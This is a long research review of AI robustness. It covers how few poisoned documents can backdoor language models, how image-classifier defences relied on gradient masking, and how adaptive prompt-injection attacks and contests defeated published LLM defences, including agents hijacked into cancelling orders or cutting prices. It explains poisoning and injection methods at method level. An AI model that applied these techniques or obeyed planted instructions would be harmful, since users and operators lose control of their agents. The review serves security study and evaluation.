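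Chatbots also give out wrong contact details when nobody has attacked them. Doyle (2025) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Pointing Users to Phishing Sites* that the security company Netcraft asked a language model where to log in to 50 brands, and 34% of the 131 addresses it gave were wrong. Willison (2024) discusses a scam victim who found a suspicious Facebook support number through Google and asked Meta's chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, which Willison attributes to hallucination, not to planted text. A customer who has just lost money to a fake airline probably won't be asked by her bank whether the chatbot hallucinated or repeated planted text, and she can't easily tell.

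### What it costs to poison training data

A planted phone number works only while an AI system can still find it, but text that gets into a model's training data could affect every product built on that model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argued that outsiders could plant such text because developers collect so much of their data from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier paper's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That much text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models.

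Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, and one earlier study used 0.1%. If so, models trained on more data would be harder to attack. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which is a lot of text to plant unnoticed.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough regardless of model size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The amount of ordinary text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase,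 then gibberish, so that a model might learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The team tested the backdoor by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing how unpredictable the resulting text was. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data, about 600 times less than the old assumption of 0.1%. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution because they learn more from each example.

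The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels, so producing them costs almost nothing. Getting them into a training set is harder, but perhaps not much harder. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, a single host had the same planted instruction on 540 pages. Developers also use Common Crawl for training, though they filter the data and remove duplicates. If only one document in 20 survived the filtering, an attacker could use a short program to write 5,000 and publish them all, which would leave 250. The attacker wouldn't know whether it had worked until the developer released the model.

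The team tested for gibberish because researchers can measure it without further training. Gibberish would mostly be a nuisance in practice, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a chatbot dangerous. In a second experiment, the team trained an existing model further so that it switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the percentage, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

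The team did test harmful behaviour at a later stage, when developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe. They taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Here too the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when Llama's clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, for example by getting hired as a contractor to write it, and could not get that access just by publishing a web page.

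Souly and colleagues did not plant a harmful behaviour in the original training data and then check whether it survived safety training. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive and say more complex behaviours may need more documents. They also tested no model above 13 billion parameters. Defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose her documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. For now, poisoning training data looks easy to attempt, but its benefit to an attacker is uncertain, so a scammer who wants card numbers quickly has little reason to prefer it to a fake support page.

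### Simple attacks and missing records

The narrow version of Apruzzese and colleagues' claim has held up. Nothing in the accounts of EchoLeak, the planted web instructions or Dark Sourcery involves computing a gradient. Defences against tiny changes to an input would not have stopped any of these attacks. A model that never obeyed planted instructions could still repeat a scammer's phone number, because a phone number isn't an instruction.

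It is less clear that real attackers lack skill. Dark Sourcery needs persistence and a call centre, but no knowledge of machine learning. EchoLeak needed specialists who could bypass several safeguards in a row. The evidence that criminals aren't doing the same comes mostly from public web pages, where such an attack wouldn't appear. Simple methods also don't justify giving AI security a low priority, since a simple attack can still cost people money if the system has no defence against it.

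AI providers could partly answer this question from their own logs. After fixing a flaw like EchoLeak, a company could publish how far back it searched for earlier attacks, what signs it looked for, and how many accounts showed them. Readers would then know what search was behind a claim of "no known exploitation", and they could trust the claim more if an outside auditor had repeated the search.

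For the phone scams, the most useful records would come from banks. When a customer reports a fake support line, the bank could ask where they got the number and, if it came from a chatbot, keep a copy of the answer and the pages it cited. Investigators could then separate numbers that scammers planted from numbers the chatbot invented. Researchers would also have to compare how often chatbots and ordinary search engines return a scammer's number for the same question, to find out whether chatbots increase this kind of fraud or just move it from elsewhere.

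## Do defences survive an attacker who adapts to them?

The EchoLeak email read like an ordinary business request, and it got past a classifier that Microsoft had installed to catch planted instructions. In many tests of defences, the developer runs a fixed list of known attacks against the new defence and reports how many succeed. These tests leave out attackers like EchoLeak's, who shape the attack to the defence.

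Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks overstates its security. The developer can design the defence with those attacks in mind, or even train on them. A real attacker comes after the defence is finished and can keep changing her attack until it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, adds that researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences. An attack may therefore fail against a new defence only because nobody has adjusted it.

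### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the model's error. A defence can make that gradient useless without making the model any harder to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the classifier. A pixel at 125 becomes 128. If the attacker raises or lowers it by 1, it still becomes 128, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack stalls because it has no direction to follow. But if the attacker lowers the pixel to 119, which is within the usual limit of 8, it rounds to 112 and the classifier's input changes by 16. The adversarial example still exists, and the rounding has even made it easier to reach. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, since the rounded image looks much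 like the original, and follow that gradient instead.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits that the developers had set for the attacker. Some of the seven used randomness rather than rounding or something like it, so the gradient pointed somewhere different each time. The team averaged over many random draws to recover a useful direction. The developers of one such defence, which resizes each image at random, had dismissed a stronger attack of this kind as "computationally impossible".

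Thermometer encoding, another of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off switches, so 0.66 becomes six on and four off. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The developers had trained their network against a weak attack, which left it vulnerable to stronger ones.

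The developers' own results contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples built on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defended network lowered it only to 80%. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker, so the second attack must have been flawed. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, or random guessing that finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.

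In response, the share of new defences that researchers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then beat all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The table gives examples from both studies. The figures are robust accuracy unless marked otherwise.

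| Defence | How it works | Developers' figure | After a better attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (2018) | Turns pixel values into rows of switches | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing (2018) | Resizes and pads each image at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (2018) | Uses a generative model to move an image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training (2020) | Keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network | 50.0% | 0.16% |
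| The Odds are Odd (2019) | Flags images whose scores change unusually under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |

k-Winners Take All is designed to mask the gradient. A tiny change to the image can change which values each layer keeps, so the error jumps and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

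A different attack defeated the detector in The Odds are Odd. Standard attacks can be detected because they either barely cross the boundary between two classes or make the classifier implausibly confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the target image until its scores matched that image's scores. After they also allowed for the detector's noise, it caught none of the altered images.

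Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but often they had reused one that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit theirs. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for published defences in general. They did report every defence they had picked, and nearly all the developers accepted the results.

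They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy beat all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly overcame this with a tool that assembles an attack from reusable parts. Across 24 defences, the tool was significantly stronger than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, on ten and about as strong or slightly stronger on the other 14.

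Some recent defences have still failed against attackers who adapt. Talluri cites 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that use an image generator to clean up each picture. The robustness of these defences collapsed once the attackers calculated the gradient correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names only two kinds of defence that have withstood adaptive tests, adversarial training and certified robustness. Both have the drawbacks and narrow limits described earlier.

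### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers who moved on to language models mostly went back to fixed lists, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, which belong to four families:

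- Three add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
- Three train the model. These are StruQ, circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign, a later model from SecAlign's developers.
- Four filter the text with a separate detector: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
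- Two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls.

The team searched for attacks in four ways, each of which repeatedly proposes text, scores the result and improves on the best attempts. The first follows gradients, which work poorly on text. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting closer to its goal. The third has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The fourth was a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team used only the methods most likely to work.

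The third method gives the fairest comparison. The team ran it on scenarios from AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that Garby and colleagues used to test CaMeL. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
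| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1%, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting used with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack.

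GPT-5 Mini is a better example of how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, yet the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the model with no added defence. The search was less successful against GPT-5 Mini than against the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would remove this difference, but they didn't show it. They also conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which is too strong for this model. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 scenarios, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, although the search's results vary a lot from run to run.

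The defences that train the model did no better. StruQ failed in every case the team tried, and circuit breakers failed every time on a standard set of harmful requests. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. In most of the successful attacks on these defences, the attacking text was written to look like instructions from the developer. All three defences were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Mądry and colleagues' method works better on images because it searches for a new attack at every training step.

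Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter can't flag them without also flagging real notes. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

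Keeping MELON's design secret would not have protected it much. On a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked. Once the attacking model had the published description, it found text that misled the agent only during the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Human attackers did best. In the 29 scenarios covered by both the contest and the automated search, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

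### Is it worth making attacks more expensive?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the way cryptography is if it fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point about images, arguing that a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

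That standard makes sense for a scientific claim about robustness, but someone running a product may also care about how much a defence slows attackers down. Most fraud is a business, and Apruzzese and colleagues argued that criminals drop attacks that cost too much. When the search succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 tries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 with no defence and 110 with MELON. These increases would hardly hinder an attacker who can retry freely.

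A real attacker often can't retry freely. The search used the agent's response to each attempt and, against filters, the detector's confidence score. An outsider who emails somebody's assistant sees neither, and 110 strange emails might attract attention. In one contest scenario, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would matter a great deal to an attacker who gets no such feedback. But this was one scenario whose participants varied widely in skill, and in another scenario the share rose from 28.8% to 43.7% when the organisers added Spotlighting to a smaller Gemini model.

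The attacker can also practise in private. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The researchers gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, the model attacked the real agent and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, offer a newly ordered item worth over $100 for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

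The economic argument is weaker still when attackers can reuse an injection. Suppose finding one that works costs $500. That would deter an attacker who hopes to steal $100 from one person. But if the same text works on everyone who uses the product, she can send it to 100,000 people, and the search costs her half a cent per person. Raising the cost of the search therefore helps most when attackers have to tailor each attack to its victim, or when the company can detect a working attack and block it before it spreads.

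The evidence from the twelve failures has two other limits. Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each developer's own benchmark, and they warn that the figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences. They also left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. The study is strong evidence that the developers' tests were misleading, but it isn't evidence against restricting what an agent can do.

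### Replies and new tests in 2026

Later tests by other teams support this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign's method on a small Qwen model. Fixed attacks had low success rates against all three, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. That figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, and the paper proposes a rival defence, so the results are better evidence that adaptive attacks work better than fixed ones than of how large the difference is.

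*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that aimed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary application code, run on each answer before the user saw it, prevented any leaks, across 15,000 attacks. Ordinary code is unusually well suited to this task, though, because developers can specify exactly which secret it should look for.

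One reply to the twelve-defence study is that defenders should combine different kinds of checks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that an attacker who can probe any single mechanism will defeat it, but would find it harder to evade several independent ones at once. This is plausible, and the combinations that failed in Nasr and colleagues' tests don't refute it, since the detectors tested were mostly similar classifiers. But nobody knows how independent two checks are until someone attacks them together.

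OpenAI has tried training against an attacker that keeps improving. GPT-Red learned by attacking a varied set of models that were learning to resist it at the same time, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on public contest scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. StruQ and MetaSecAlign did far worse under adaptive attack. However, OpenAI tested its own model with the same attacker that had supplied the training examples, and a different attacker might find attacks that GPT-Red never learned. Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved".

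A model that fully resists a weaker attacker can still fail against a stronger one, as a test at Google DeepMind shows. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack a model in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. The agents tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the model couldn't pass just by recognising harm. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the agents, the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. When Argon ran them against itself, it resisted 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 in only 66. Google had turned off its external defences for the test, so the figures don't show how well the whole product resists attack.

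### What a successful test would look like

The best example of success so far is the CIFAR-10 network for which Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy in 2017. Athalye and colleagues attacked it a year later and measured 47%, and RobustBench now lists 44.04% after years of stronger attacks. The success is modest, since the network gets more than half the altered images wrong, but the original claim has held. A defence for language models would have a comparable record if outsiders spent several years attacking it and its reported success rate barely changed.

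The developer first has to make a claim specific enough for a test to disprove, for example, that an attacker who knows the design and can make 1,000 attempts will succeed in fewer than 5% of the listed tasks. The testers should then report the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, so that readers can see whether it has levelled off or is still climbing, which would mean the test ended too soon.

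Testers should also count a scenario as a successful attack if any method worked on it. Suppose one method fools a model in half the scenarios and a second method fools it in the other half. Reported separately, each method has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can use both succeeds in every scenario.

A low success rate may mean that the attack was weak, so testers need to show that the same attack works on the undefended model. They should also report how many ordinary tasks the defended system still completes, because a filter can stop attacks by blocking nearly everything. Nasr and colleagues recommend including human attackers and telling them about every defence in the system. Automated attackers have improved since then. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human participants had in the contest scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds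 of attack that it misses.

Outsiders can't easily repeat most of this work. According to Kurakin and colleagues, most teams withhold their attacking models for fear of misuse. The only reproducible open-source attacker Kurakin's team found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model with its external defences on. The team's own attacker, also run on an openly available model, succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 attempts. A developer who tested only with the public tool would have overestimated the system's security. Companies could give outside testers supervised access to their strongest attackers without publishing them.

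Defences that restrict an agent's actions also need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out such a test for CaMeL and similar systems. The attacker knows the security policy and can try to fake the labels that record where data came from, or persuade the user to approve a dangerous action. These systems are a real advance over filters and training if they withstand such attacks. Otherwise, their developers will have repeated the mistake of trusting tests in which the attacker never tried to beat the design.

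## Are more capable models harder to fool?

Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable. If this also makes models more robust, separate research on robustness is less urgent. This is plausible, since a more capable model should be better at recognizing that instructions in a newsletter to send the contents of an inbox are suspicious. But a more capable model can also carry out those instructions more competently, and it can help an attacker write better ones.

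Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrusted intuitive arguments like these, so in *Safetywashing* they measured the relationship between ability and robustness. They gave each of 26 chat models an ability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on tests of robustness. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and a negative correlation means the more capable models tended to be less robust.

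| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Questions about what a passage implies, written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and added sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by following gradients | −28.4% |
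| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that a language model writes and refines | −42.8% |

Ability helps a model pass ANLI because it has to work out the right answer, whereas passing a jailbreak test means refusing to do something it may well be able to do. A weak model can also pass a jailbreak test by failing to write a usable harmful answer, which may explain part of the negative correlation. With 26 models, a correlation of about −30% could easily be chance, so these figures show that ability didn't help much, but not that it hurt. The PGD figure comes from 63 adversarially trained networks, which often trade accuracy for robustness anyway.

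Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve on its own. By that standard, jailbreaks deserved separate work in 2024, but photographs that are hard to classify did not.

### Giving a model longer to think

Those chat models predate the reasoning models that now dominate, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A developer can let a reasoning model write more steps without retraining it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks, without adversarial training for the tasks, and in many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero.

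Zaremba and colleagues changed only how long the model reasoned, so their results are good evidence that longer reasoning can itself make a model harder to fool. They also found important exceptions where extra reasoning didn't help, and explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

One condition for longer reasoning to improve robustness is that the attacker can't see it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also benefit from longer reasoning. But when the intermediate steps were accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each additional step is another chance to reveal a secret, which the attacker can read even if the final answer leaves it out. If each step has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret, 100 steps reveal it about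 10% of the time and 500 steps about 39% of the time.

Training also affects how much reasoning helps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In the experiments, reasoning greatly helped models that were already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training, and differences in model size didn't explain the results. If this is right, reasoning makes robustness training more valuable, because the model has to recognise an attack before reasoning can help against it.

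### What the public contests found

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack 22 leading models. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated scenarios, with tasks such as shopping or handling medical records. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Instructions planted in material the agents read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

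Gray Swan's team found some tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, but there were too many exceptions to rely on it. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on ability benchmarks, without a matching gain in robustness. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, though the two models had similar abilities. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason made it slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

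*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

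Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that better-scoring models tended to be somewhat harder to attack, but it wasn't statistically significant. With 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant by the usual standard, so this test could easily miss a real effect.

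Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.5% of the time and attacks on Kimi 4.8%. Among Anthropic's models, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable ones, falling from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest, to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than raw ability. Ability may still help among models that the same company trained in similar ways, although a company might also work harder to protect its best model.

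A low average success rate can hide serious weaknesses. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

### Falling rates in the 2026 system cards

Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed against a new model in its system card, the document that describes the model's tests. The best-known figures are based on attacks that Gray Swan collected through its contests. Testers replay these attacks against the new model and estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

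The first column below comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The second comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Anthropic's card, July 2026 | OpenAI's card, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
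| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |

The two columns aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's card describes 1,810 attacks, while TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, gives 1,130 for Anthropic's card. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger set, so Astra's 8.5% might have been lower on the smaller one.

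Within each column, newer models usually do better, and the gains are large. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, in which very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, a 4.7% chance per attempt would have produced a 99% success rate after a hundred. So some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who can choose her target will look for the easy ones.

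It's much less clear that ability caused the improvement. OpenAI credits Astra's gains to adversarial training with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Red's planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but Gray Swan's figure barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model with more robustness training can therefore improve against one attacker but hardly at all against another.

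Whether a more capable model is harder to fool can depend on the test. Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 models, was harder to attack than the other two, Terra and Luna, in the figures Schneier on Security quotes. But Sol was slightly easier to fool than either of them on OpenAI's own tests, for which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

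The setting in which a model is used can affect how easily it is fooled more than the model's generation does. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

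Safeguards worked much better in Anthropic's tests of browser agents. VentureBeat reported that without them, attacks succeeded on 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, an early version of a more powerful model. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%, and also turning off its reasoning brought it to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 also had a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That is an impressive result, but a sample of 129 could include no vulnerable scenarios even if about 2% of similar ones were vulnerable.

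### Old attacks and new attackers

Replaying a fixed collection of attacks becomes less informative as models improve. In 2025, most models failed in nearly every scenario of Gray Swan's first collection within 10 to 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that a year later the collection's attacks had a success rate near zero against Mythos Preview, even after 100 attempts. In the browser test, 5.9% of attempts against the same model still succeeded. TechFeed reports that a new collection has replaced the old one because Claude models had nearly beaten it.

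Attacks that work on weak models often fail on strong ones. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their contest and replayed them against all the models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of tries against the other models. A test made up mostly of attacks that broke weaker models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks on their own models for robustness research, so a later model may have been trained on attacks similar to those in the test.

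Go programs play far better than any human, but they can still lose to an attacker that keeps searching for weaknesses. Go has no equivalent of the usual trade-off in image classification between accuracy and robustness, since playing well already means withstanding an opponent. Yet researchers had trained an adversary that could beat KataGo, a leading program. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three ways of defending KataGo, including replacing the type of neural network it used. One defended version withstood the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won again with a slight variation on its old strategy.

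The Go result refutes the general claim that superhuman average performance makes a system robust. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because a language model, unlike a Go program, can read a description of an attack and consider whether somebody is trying to trick it.

Whether scale helps defenders also depends on how quickly attackers benefit from it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that, in experiments with several families of language models on classification tasks, attackers had the advantage over adversarial training at every model size. If the defender used ten times as much computation, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than a tenfold increase in her own. However, the trend improved for the defender as models grew, so larger adversarially trained models might eventually give her the advantage. Greater scale has also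 made adversarial training more effective on images, though this took an enormous amount of computation.

Attackers also benefit directly from better models. In the Google DeepMind test described earlier, Gemini 4 Argon withstood attacks by the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in every scenario, but it did not always withstand attacks by Argon itself. Testing against Flash alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

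Most of the evidence is therefore consistent. Newer models resist older attacks better, which protects people from criminals who copy attacks they find online. But system cards usually give an average over many scenarios, whereas the Go adversary searched for one weakness it could exploit every time. An attacker who has access to the newest model and time to practise on it is more like the Go adversary.

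### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A developer could train one family of models at four sizes and make two copies of each, one with adversarial training against prompt injection and one with only ordinary training. Testers would then build an attacker from each size and run every attacker against every copy, giving each attacker the same number of attempts and full knowledge of the defence. The scenarios would have to be new, and any filters turned off.

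| Explanation | What the results would show |
| --- | --- |
| Ability itself makes models robust | Without adversarial training, larger models resist attackers of their own size better than smaller models do |
| Robustness training does most of the work | Size helps the adversarially trained copies much more than the others |
| Attackers gain as much as defenders | Larger models resist small attackers better, but the success rate stays level when both grow together |

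Each of these explanations could be partly right, so measuring the size of each effect would matter more than choosing between them. Testers should also repeat the experiment with short and long reasoning, and report how many scenarios fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. If only the average improved with model size, the number of such scenarios would hardly change.

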